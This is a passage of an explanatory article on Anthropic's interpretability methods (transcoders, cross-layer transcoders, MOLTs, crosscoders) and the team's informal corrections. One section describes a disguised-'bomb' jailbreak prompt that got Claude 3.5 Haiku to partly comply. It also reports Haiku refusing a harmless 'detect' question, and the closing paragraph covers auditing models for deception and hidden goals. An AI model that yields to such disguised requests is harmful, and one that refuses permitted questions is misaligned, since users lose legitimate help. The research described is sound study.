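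Olah built a small example in which this happens. The original network replaces each input with its absolute value, which takes two units per input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each input is zero or, with some probability, a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the true units. Olah then made one data point appear again and again:

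p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

Three faithful features, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃), reproduce the network's output on p. But a single feature can do so as well, for example

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

if it writes its activation to all three outputs. At p it equals 1, so the output is correct. Any single input is too weak to activate it.

The faithful and memorizing solutions have the same reconstruction error on p, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. That is the memorizing solution, whose mechanism is false, under either of two penalties. A penalty that counts active features is 3 for the faithful solution and 1 for the memorizing one. A penalty on activation times output size is 3 for the faithful solution and √3, or about 1.7, for the memorizing one.

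The difference appears when an input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network outputs (1.1, 1, 1) on the first three positions, while the memorizing feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because it treats the three inputs as one.

In Olah's experiment, a memorizing feature of this kind appeared when p made up just 5% of the training data. The features for the three separate inputs also shifted so that they no longer fired on p. The strength of the transcoder's memorization depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

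Such a feature would be correct if the original network had memorized p. Language models very likely memorize some text, and in 2024 Olah speculated that they might have a great many features for it. His toy model shows that a transcoder can also produce such a feature for a network that has memorized nothing, which makes these features harder to interpret. Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences.

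Olah sorts the concerns about transcoders into simplicity, which affects how long an explanation takes to understand, and faithfulness, which affects whether it is true. He writes that the team was most concerned about faithfulness. The note is informal, and he asks readers to hold all its claims with low confidence, but it does prove that a transcoder can be unfaithful to a single layer even though it has to match that layer's output.

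### Jacobians as a test and a remedy

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two tables are

original: (1 0 0), (0 1 0), (0 0 1)

memorizing feature: (1 1 1), (1 1 1), (1 1 1)

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

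Six of the nine entries differ by 1, so the memorizing feature adds an extra penalty of 6. Comparing full tables would take a great deal of compute in a language model, but training can instead compare the two layers' responses to random directions, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. In the toy model this removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three inputs stayed slightly off their true directions.

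Olah points out two weaknesses of Jacobian matching. First, a transcoder can correct its Jacobian while largely avoiding the sparsity penalty, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable if the original layer is in superposition. If the layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one large response for the feature that is present and nine small ones for things that are absent. A transcoder that matched this Jacobian perfectly would also reproduce the nine small responses, which it is supposed to remove.

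In July 2025, a month before Olah's note, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, had already used Jacobians to compare transcoders with an alternative. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction. If 100 features are active, the transcoder can therefore respond to small changes in at most 100 independent directions, while the original MLP may respond to many more. A mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) replaces each feature with a switch and a matrix:

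f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

The first factor determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The product UₜVₜ acts on the whole input x. In the researchers' best runs, each product covered between 32 and 512 dimensions. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) independently proposed a closely related design.

On the 18-layer research model, MOLTs matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same L0. The transcoders' match also seemed to worsen as they grew, while the MOLTs' match was more stable. This is a second sign, from a different measurement, that scaling up transcoders makes them less faithful. The researchers had not yet repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had compared only reconstruction in the middle layer. In that comparison, the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024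 times as much computation.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the MOLTs' better match to the larger number of directions in which a MOLT can respond. By Olah's argument, though, some of what a MOLT can reproduce may be clutter from superposition, which would make part of its advantage less valuable than it looks. MOLTs are also harder to use. A transform has no fixed output direction, so researchers need separate SAEs to identify what it acts on, and the graphs become more unwieldy. Some transforms had no clear role, such as those that switch on at words like "is".

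Jacobians have also cast doubt on whether some transcoder features correspond to anything in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many features closely follow a single MLP neuron in both input and output. In late layers, these "neuron features" made up about half or more of all feature activations. They accounted for most of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, and the remaining features matched poorly.

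Shabalin, who was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Piotrowski, who works at Anthropic, also found that neuron features tend to recur across transcoders trained from different random starts. Neuron features made up 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features in dictionaries of about 32,000 features, but only 10,500 of 22,000 in dictionaries of a million. About half the recurring features in the larger dictionaries therefore don't follow a neuron, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the model.

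In the same study, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the output. This method reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but when used in the model, it kept the predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns to lower its reconstruction error therefore has little effect on what the model does.

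### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Layer-by-layer matching constrains a CLT less than it constrains other transcoders. A feature that reads the first layer can write directly to the output of the twentieth, even if the original model passes the information through several nonlinear steps in between. This flexibility makes the paths in CLT graphs shorter.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an example of the risk in March 2025. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the chain with features at the first layer. Its graph omits an interaction that appears in the PLT graph, where Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The researchers write that if the original model works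 as the PLT graph shows, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

They could not settle the question, because nobody knows the true circuit in a language model. Georg Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network whose circuit they did know. They published the study online in February 2026, and it later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. The network computes

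(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first layer tests the two pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, for instance, e equals 1 and f equals 0. The sum e + f + g + h reaches 2 only if the two values in each pair differ, so i equals 1 for four of the 16 inputs and 0 for the rest.

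Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with up to 32 features per layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one true combination and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, like entries in a lookup table. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal. PLTs trained on the same network kept the second step.

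The network itself cannot produce a true result without the second-layer neuron. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly, and would not show that the network uses the two XOR results to reach it.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It charges for a feature's combined output weights:

‖W‖ = √(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + …)

If a feature already writes to one layer with weights of size 1, writing to a second layer with weights of the same size raises the penalty from 1 to √2, or about 1.4. Using a separate feature for the second layer would raise it to 2. Across N layers, the penalty is √N for a single feature and N for separate features. Anthropic's penalty also applies a tanh, which makes the increase from writing to another layer even smaller for a strongly active feature, because its penalty has already levelled off.

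One reader of the study objected that faithfulness matters because of what happens on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the CLT fails. The researchers were interested in the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs. For example, a model that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses the method taught at school would give the same answer to every input. The reader still cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

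A hand-built lookup table shows how easily such a test can miss the skipped step. Give each of the four true combinations one early feature, such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

for the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, and let each feature write its activation to i. This table gives the same value of i as the network for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. It differs only further out. At a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the network outputs 0.5 and the table outputs 0. The CLT that the researchers trained had different weights, but the same could easily happen with it: a tester might try thousands of new inputs and conclude that the circuit was right.

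Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters if a one-layer CLT can compute the whole function. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. This seems right for anyone using the graph as an explanation, although the skipped step matters less to someone who only needs a sparse approximation.

### Evidence from language models

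Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 Small. If early features do the work of later ones, a CLT should have more active features in the first layer and fewer afterwards. In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. PLTs trained jointly in an otherwise matched setup had similar numbers across layers.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and Google DeepMind's public per-layer transcoders, and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the support for the model's top answer. Nearly all of the support came from the first two layers with the CLT, but it built up steadily over the whole model with the per-layer transcoders. The researchers give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another, and the abstract of the ICML version omits it.

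The GPT-2 comparison is more informative, because the two Gemma dictionaries came from different groups and may differ for other reasons. Neither result shows whether the CLT skipped a step or made a legitimate simplification. When the original model only repeats a feature at every layer, as in the Copenhagen chain, a CLT should represent it once, in an early layer, which also shifts support to the first layers.

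Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT had 360 active features per token and could distribute them freely over 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would justify, which the researchers consider consistent with Lange's explanation. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. A second CLT, trained with a penalty instead of a fixed total, also peaked in layer 16. The pile-up in the first layer of GPT-2 therefore does not occur in every CLT.

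The most specific evidence from Lange and colleagues concerns the MIT License, a short software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, features for words related to selling combine with features active in lists of present-tense verbs to produce this answer, which suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar and uses memory to correct the result. In the CLT graph, the "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular words or fire almost everywhere, so a reader would conclude that the model simply looks the answer up.

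The present-tense features fired as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect with an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features.

One reader thought this showed only that the CLT had missed a feature in one case. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the training loss favors leaving such features out, and said they were working on more cases. They also concede that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLT. The steering results make this less likely, because the features affect the original model's answer consistently with the PLT graph. Still, one memorized sentence isn't enough to tell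 how often CLTs leave out real steps.

Lange and colleagues proposed penalizing a feature's output at each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would be about N instead of √N, but they had not tried it. A reader who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. It also widened the range of output sizes, which made the tanh penalty harder to tune. Lange and colleagues' other proposals include letting each feature write only to the next few layers. Short steps could still disappear, but an early feature could no longer bypass most of the model.

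### Whether a model has one circuit to find

The disagreement between the two graphs for the MIT License also raises the problem that a behaviour may have more than one valid circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections between attention heads and MLPs while preserving the behaviour. The model's task was to copy from an earlier sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C".

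The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it three times per model on each of five token sets: four ranging from rare to common, and a mixed set as a control. This produced 75 circuits with different structures. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of a specialised mechanism.

Further tests pointed to a single mechanism. Connections that ACDC had found for only one set of tokens also helped with the others, and a core of connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common tokens without breaking the copying. Even repeated ACDC runs on the same set gave different circuits. The researchers suspect that the model has redundant routes, and that small differences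 in the input determine which ones ACDC keeps.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those the method had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflates the circuit's apparent accuracy and recommend keeping only the connections the method selected.

ACDC's circuits consist of the model's own heads and MLPs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to graphs of transcoder features, but it does mean that two graphs can differ without either being wrong. The Boolean network is a clearer case, because the CLT left out a neuron that the computation needs. When two graphs of a language model disagree, researchers can look for an intervention for which the graphs predict different outcomes, such as suppressing the present-tense features in the case of the licence.

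Some researchers have stopped using a trained substitute for the MLP layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons and report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Circuits found this way can't include a feature that the model lacks, although the method could still select one of several equally good circuits.

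## Circuits Updates that corrected or narrowed earlier claims

Olah's admission that he had underrated the move to transcoders is one of many times the team revised its published views, usually in an informal note. Outright retractions are rare. None of the best-documented revisions withdraws a paper's main claim, and the closest to a retraction concerns a single diagram. In most of the others, the team narrowed a claim, redefined a term or stopped using a method, without withdrawing the original result.

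### A wrong diagram and a wrong formula

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues measured how far attention heads in a two-layer model build on one another's output. They multiplied the weight matrices of two heads and took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To save computation, their software changed the order of the matrices. This is safe for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, because Tr(AB) always equals Tr(BA). It isn't safe for the Frobenius norm. Take, for example,

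A = (0 1), (0 0) and B = (1 0), (0 0)

Here AB is zero everywhere, so its norm is 0, but BA equals A and has a norm of 1.

Olah explains the mistake in a correction at the end of the paper's page, which shows the old plot next to the new one. The faulty measure had picked out the kind of composition that induction heads use and filtered out other kinds. The corrected plot shows more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of induction heads still holds, so the correction retracts one diagram and qualifies the section around it.

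The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* opens with a smaller correction. The team had given the range of an SAE's random starting weights as ±1/n, where n is the size of the input, but it should have been ±1/√n. For an input of 4,096 numbers, the wrong formula gives starting weights that are 64 times too small.

### Methods the team stopped using

*Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022) introduced SoLU, an activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its activation. SoLU multiplies each input by its softmax share within the layer, so the strongest inputs suppress the rest. According to the description in RSS Parrot's copy of the thread's feed, SoLU increased the fraction of neurons that seem to match concepts people can understand.

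In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that SoLU "wasn't the right approach to that specific problem". They said this in half a sentence of an announcement about a new working group and gave no reason. This was a change of practice, but the original finding stands. They did not dispute the measurements from 2022, and three months earlier, members of the team had still cited the SoLU paper's findings about middle-layer neurons as consistent with their own new results.

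The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests a likely reason. In it, Brian Chen and Olah gave more detail on the team's failed attempts to train models without superposition. In a one-layer model trained to have few active neurons, one neuron responded to three different kinds of input, and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model could still tell them apart by combining the neuron with the residual stream. When Chen and Olah prevented this, another neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the activation to predict what came next.

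They also showed how one neuron can represent three separate concepts in this way. Let its activation x be 1 for concept A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and let the model compute the scores

x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8

At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A wins. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B wins. At x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C wins. Chen and Olah used a training penalty rather than SoLU, but the risk is probably similar. The neurons may look cleaner only because the mixing has moved somewhere harder to study.

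The team also replaced the SAE training recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity*. In the April 2024 issue, Tom Conerly and others wrote that with large dictionaries, the old recipe often gave a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. They believed that the most important change concerned the length of each feature's direction. The old recipe fixed every length at 1. The new one lets the length vary but charges for it:

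penalty = λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, an SAE whose direction vectors can vary in length could halve every activation, double the length of every vector and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Conerly and colleagues had not tested every change separately and expected some to be unnecessary. Their criticism concerned large dictionaries, so it does not apply to the features that Bricken and colleagues had described in a one-layer model.

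Bricken and colleagues had reported that in very wide SAEs trained with the old recipe, most features fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, helped diagnose the problem by finding that the encoder directions of these features were almost identical, even across training runs. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan proposed an explanation. The old recipe subtracted a constant offset from the input, so neurons that were usually almost silent supplied a steady nonzero signal. They suggested that features that had not become useful all put weight on this signal, which kept them off. The encoder formula in the April recipe no longer subtracts the offset.

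In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton recommended ghost grads, a technique for reviving dead features by adding a term to the loss that pushes them toward whatever the SAE has failed to reconstruct. It often left no dead features, but roughly doubled the computation. In the February issue, Conerly reported that a bug had made the software treat every feature as dead at the start of training. Oddly, the bug had lowered the training loss. Conerly added that ghost grads were a big improvement for one-layer models but had made little difference in early experiments on larger ones.

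In the March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Templeton and others wrote that they no longer saw meaningful improvements from several techniques they had recommended. Links from the earlier issues show that ghost grads was one of these. They maintained that the techniques had improved the training process of the time, but that other changes had superseded them. This qualifies the earlier advice by limiting its benefit to an older setup. The team didn't publish the new setup until five weeks later. Until then, outside researchers knew that the advice was out of date but not what to do instead, and the advice might still have been right for anyone using the 2023 recipe.

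### A penalty that failed and then worked

The February 2024 issue also had a negative result about shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make activations too small. Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Trenton Bricken tried a penalty that levels off:

penalty on an activation f = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

The penalty's slope is A/cosh²(Bf). At f = 0, where a feature is just about to fire, the slope is A, the same as for an L1 penalty of strength A. At Bf = 3 it has fallen to about 1% of A, so the penalty barely shrinks strongly active features.

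This gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, often by a wide margin. But the features were much harder to interpret, and many more were dense, meaning they fired on a large share of tokens. The densest fired more than 10% of the time. The researchers varied both constants and made small changes to the architecture, but could not fix or explain the problem. They set the approach aside and wrote in the same note that it "no longer seems promising".

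The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, published on 6 September, in effect failed to reproduce the team's earlier negative result on the tanh penalty. Templeton and others compared six SAE designs and found that the one with the tanh penalty produced about as many dense features as the others, and that these were about as easy to interpret. Their best guess was that the April recipe had solved the problem, but they had not run the experiments that would show which change was responsible. The team had previously given up on the penalty, but by January 2025 it was part of their standard recipe, and two months later it appeared in the loss of the CLT, one of their main methods.

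The team later revised its view of dense features. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Batson wrote that the team had often assumed these features were noise. They inspected the ten densest features of the 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found plausible interpretations for six, mostly low-level ones such as commas, newlines and content words. Ten features from one dictionary are too few to establish whether dense features are generally noise, but they do show that the assumption was too broad.

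Three days after publication, Chen and Batson thanked Nanda in a dated edit for pointing out two papers on dense SAE features. Both papers had found that these features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. Chen and Batson looked for such pairs in the CLT and found none. The two dense features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of −0.14, compared with −1 for exact opposites. They noted that the two kinds of features may differ in geometry because SAE features represent something, while CLT features transform something.

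### The definition of a linear representation

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defined a representation as linear if each feature corresponds to a direction and the model adds up the directions of the features that are present. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah called this definition "quite confusing" because it joined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Olah credited work on multidimensional features by Joshua Engels and colleagues with helping the team see that its writing was unclear.

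A day-of-the-week feature shows the difference. Suppose that a model places the seven days around a circle:

v = r (cos θ · u + sin θ · w)

Here u and w are perpendicular directions, θ represents the day, and r is how strongly the feature is present. No single direction represents the day of the week, so the old definition would exclude this feature or split it into seven features. Under the new definition, it is linear if the model can add it to other features and changing r doesn't change the day.

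The new definition still excludes some representations, though a redefinition that turns an apparent counterexample into an ordinary case deserves some suspicion. The neuron that meant one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active violates the scaling condition, and Chen and Olah had already described it as contrary to the linear representation hypothesis. Olah also argued that the older evidence still holds. For example, a probe that detects Tuesday needs only the direction for Tuesday, whether or not that direction is part of a circle.

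In the same note, Olah acknowledged that *Toy Models* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features and that the team had never published it. He was also not at all confident that the new definition would last. The revision qualifies the 2022 claim by separating the part the team relies on from the rest. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional. But if representations are not linear in the mathematical sense, he thought researchers would have to start again on basic questions such as how to think about a model's weights.

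### Reproducing the skip-trigram tables

Elhage and colleagues had claimed that a one-layer transformer with only attention works like a table of word-pair statistics combined with skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" where an earlier A makes C more likely after B. They read these patterns directly off the weights and used them to explain odd errors. Because a head chooses where to attend separately from what to copy, one that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

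In the July 2024 issue, Nicholas Turner, Adam Pearce, Bricken and Jermyn reported that these tables were "quite fiddly to reproduce" and unexpectedly sensitive to details of how they trained the model. They included the settings that had worked. In their best runs, between 25% and 75% of the entries were interpretable skip-trigrams, alongside many that simply copied a token. They advised being suspicious of any table where less than about 10% of the entries were interpretable skip-trigrams, because a researcher may then be interpreting patterns that aren't there. They also got slightly better tables by taking more account of how common each token is when choosing which entries to show.

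The reproduction was difficult but eventually succeeded. It narrows the 2021 claim to models trained with some care and implies that a few readable entries are not enough evidence. But Turner and colleagues did not revisit the broader claim that such a model can be understood as a set of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram has no fixed effect, because a head's attention to token A also depends on every other token in the context, a dependence Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

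In the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah restated an argument from the 2021 paper and withdrew none of its claims. The paper had treated positive eigenvalues in a certain weight matrix as a sign that a head copies tokens. Olah explained why this works in terms of features, a vocabulary the team lacked in 2021. A copying head turns each feature X into a feature for saying X, so the large entries of the matrix lie along its diagonal, which makes the eigenvalues positive.

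### Crosscoders and features that belong to one model

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of features for several layers or models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used one to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. The researchers presented some striking examples but wrote that these were "cherrypicked" and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

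Four months later, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, examined the problem. On models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers traced this to the loss:

loss = Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢ,ₘ‖

Here m indexes the two models, and dᵢ,ₘ is the direction of feature i in model m. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it is used in. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4, and an exclusive feature has a net benefit of 2. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be included.

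A simulation with known features supported this explanation. Exclusive features were denser than shared ones when there were 1,024 learnable features for 700 true ones, but not when there were 4,096 for 450. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and cut the penalty on these to 10–20% of the usual level. After this change, they judged that most of the exclusive features in two real comparisons had become interpretable.

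Lindsey and colleagues had disclosed the failure from the start, so the later note diagnosed and repaired it rather than correcting an earlier claim. The note did narrow another observation, that each model in Anthropic's comparisons had almost the same number of exclusive features. Connor Kissane and others had not seen this symmetry in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which used the open model Gemma 2 2B, and the simulation did not produce it either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the symmetry probably came from their own models or training setup.

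*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a later paper from outside Anthropic, reports that a crosscoder trained with a different method, BatchTopK, finds more concepts that are genuinely specific to the chat model. Some features that seem exclusive to one model may therefore be products of the sparsity penalty.

### Second looks at *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*

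The April 2025 issue qualified *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* a month after its publication, the quickest such qualification of a major paper. The paper had studied a prompt that disguises the word "bomb" and gets Claude 3.5 Haiku to partly comply with a request for instructions. According to the paper, the model refuses only once it recognises that the request is about making a bomb. There, Chen and Lindsey described a related prompt that spells the word with spaces between the letters. Haiku refused, but the attribution graph contained no features specific to making bombs.

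They then replaced "make" with "detect", which made the request harmless. Haiku still refused, and answered as if the user had asked about creating explosives. It also refused a question about how to detect a "B O M B", although it answered the same question in normal spelling. Chen and Lindsey wrote that the first result "appears to contradict" the paper's explanation. The explanation can still be right for the paper's own prompts, but it doesn't explain in general why Haiku refuses such requests. The graph showed that there was another cause but not what it was, because many of the inputs to the harmful-request features were error nodes.

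An appendix to the same note describes a problem that affects more than one prompt. Chen and Lindsey had labelled features using internal data, but the public examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow. The public examples made one feature in the "bomb" group look specific to making bombs, but it fired more strongly on a made-up username containing "bombayrocks" than on "How to make a bomb". Outsiders who used the public pages to check the paper's labels could therefore have misjudged some of them.

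One follow-up supported the paper's claim that Haiku uses many of the same features for a text and its translation. Jermyn and Wes Gurnee had noticed that this overlap grows with the length of the text, which could mean that it came from features unrelated to meaning. In the September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, they compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs matched, but less when the paragraphs were unrelated. They took this as support for the original reading, since features unrelated to meaning are unlikely to explain the trend.

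Nearly all of this work depends on labelling a feature from the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. A later note by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Turner, in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, qualified this practice by describing two "green" features that look alike by these standards. Both fire when Claude is asked the color of grass. Suppressing one, which is connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal color codes, leaves the answer the same, while suppressing the other changes it to "Red".

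The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With the standard information, the score was 0.446, barely better than chance. It improved to 0.355 when Claude was also given the later features that each candidate connects to. The test shows that a sensible label can be poor evidence of what a feature causes, but not how often ordinary labels fail in this way, because the researchers picked groups whose features looked alike.

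### How long the revisions took, and who finds them

The delays below are the times between publications, based on the dates in RSS Parrot's copy of the feed. The researchers may have changed their minds much earlier.

| Subject | First published | Revised | Delay | Kind of revision | Outside prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-trigram tables | December 2021 | July 2024 | 31 months | Difficult reproduction | None mentioned |
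| SoLU | June 2022 | April 2024 | 22 months | Change of practice | None mentioned |
| Linear representation | September 2022 | July 2024 | 23 months | Redefinition | Engels and colleagues |
| SAE recipe | October 2023 | April 2024 | 7 months | Change of practice | Nanda, on one problem |
| Ghost grads | January 2024 | March 2024 | 2 months | Qualification | None mentioned |
| Tanh penalty | February 2024 | September 2024 | 6 months | Negative result not reproduced | None mentioned |
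| Crosscoder comparison | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months | Diagnosis and repair | Kissane, on symmetry |
| Bomb refusals | March 2025 | April 2025 | 1 month | Qualification | None mentioned |

The team revised its training advice within seven months, but took about two years or more to revise its claims from 2021 and 2022. This is partly because the team was constantly training SAEs, so bad training advice soon caused problems. A loose definition can go unnoticed for much longer, and this one did until outsiders with a different idea of what a feature could be pointed it out.

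Readers of the original publications won't always learn about later revisions. The comments and replications section of *A Mathematical Framework* includes the corrected diagram and a summary of later research up to February 2023, but nothing on the page mentions the problem with the skip-trigram tables. The ghost grads notes each have a line at the top that links to the March 2024 issue. In the February 2024 issue, two notes have such a line but the tanh note does not, so its readers still see the approach described as unpromising.

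The feed also gave readers little notice of these corrections. The April 2024 entry describes the issue only as a collection of small updates and doesn't mention SoLU or the new recipe. The August 2024 entry lists evaluations and a reproduction of another group's method, but not the reversal on tanh. The team knew that readers could miss later additions to its papers. In January 2024 it started a digest of new comments because some arrive long after publication and "might not be seen".

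### The case for and against informal corrections

The best argument for correcting claims in informal notes is speed. Conerly could report the ghost grads bug within a month, in a few paragraphs, without finding out why the bug helped. Some useful results would probably never have appeared without the notes, because they were too slight for a paper. In the August 2024 issue, for instance, Emmanuel Ameisen and Batson described their attempt to reproduce a method in which a model explains its own features. The method worked for simple concepts in a small model and less often in larger ones.

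Henighan made a more general case for provisional claims in April 2024, using the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to develop ideas about engines that physicists still rely on. Henighan thought superposition might well turn out to be wrong too, and that work based on it could still be useful. This is a fair defence of publishing early, but it is much weaker if people keep using a claim because nobody told them the team had dropped it.

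The main objection is that readers may treat informal notes as formal papers. The "lab meeting" preface, which was already in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) and is unchanged in the June 2026 issue, covers both Olah's speculation about dark matter and a training recipe that the team offered to outside groups as a starting point. Lindsey and colleagues called their crosscoder work preliminary and below the standard of a full paper, yet the title of the replication calls it a "paper".

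Hedging also makes retraction almost unnecessary. If researchers write only that a method seems promising, they can say their views have changed when it fails, without withdrawing anything. The shortage of retractions is therefore only weak evidence that the original claims were sound. It is also only weak evidence of evasion, because many of the claims were about what worked in a particular setup and may have been true there.

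The team also dates its corrections inconsistently. It dated an edit about related work in April 2025 and another in the October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, after Lee Sharkey pointed out earlier research that a note had missed. The corrections to the 2021 diagram and the 2025 formula have no dates, so a researcher who relied on either can't tell from the page whether they used the corrected version.

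The informal format seems worth keeping, because most of these revisions would otherwise have gone unpublished. Its worst fault is that readers of the original may never hear of the change. Adding one dated line and a link to the original would fix this.

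## How Anthropic used the methods after disclosing their limits

In their March 2025 case studies, Lindsey and colleagues were optimistic about using their method to audit models for deception or hidden goals, but cautioned against exaggerating how ready their tools were. They said they might get lucky and catch a problem, but there was a very significant chance that they would miss the computation that mattered. In a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use), a search that found nothing would therefore provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

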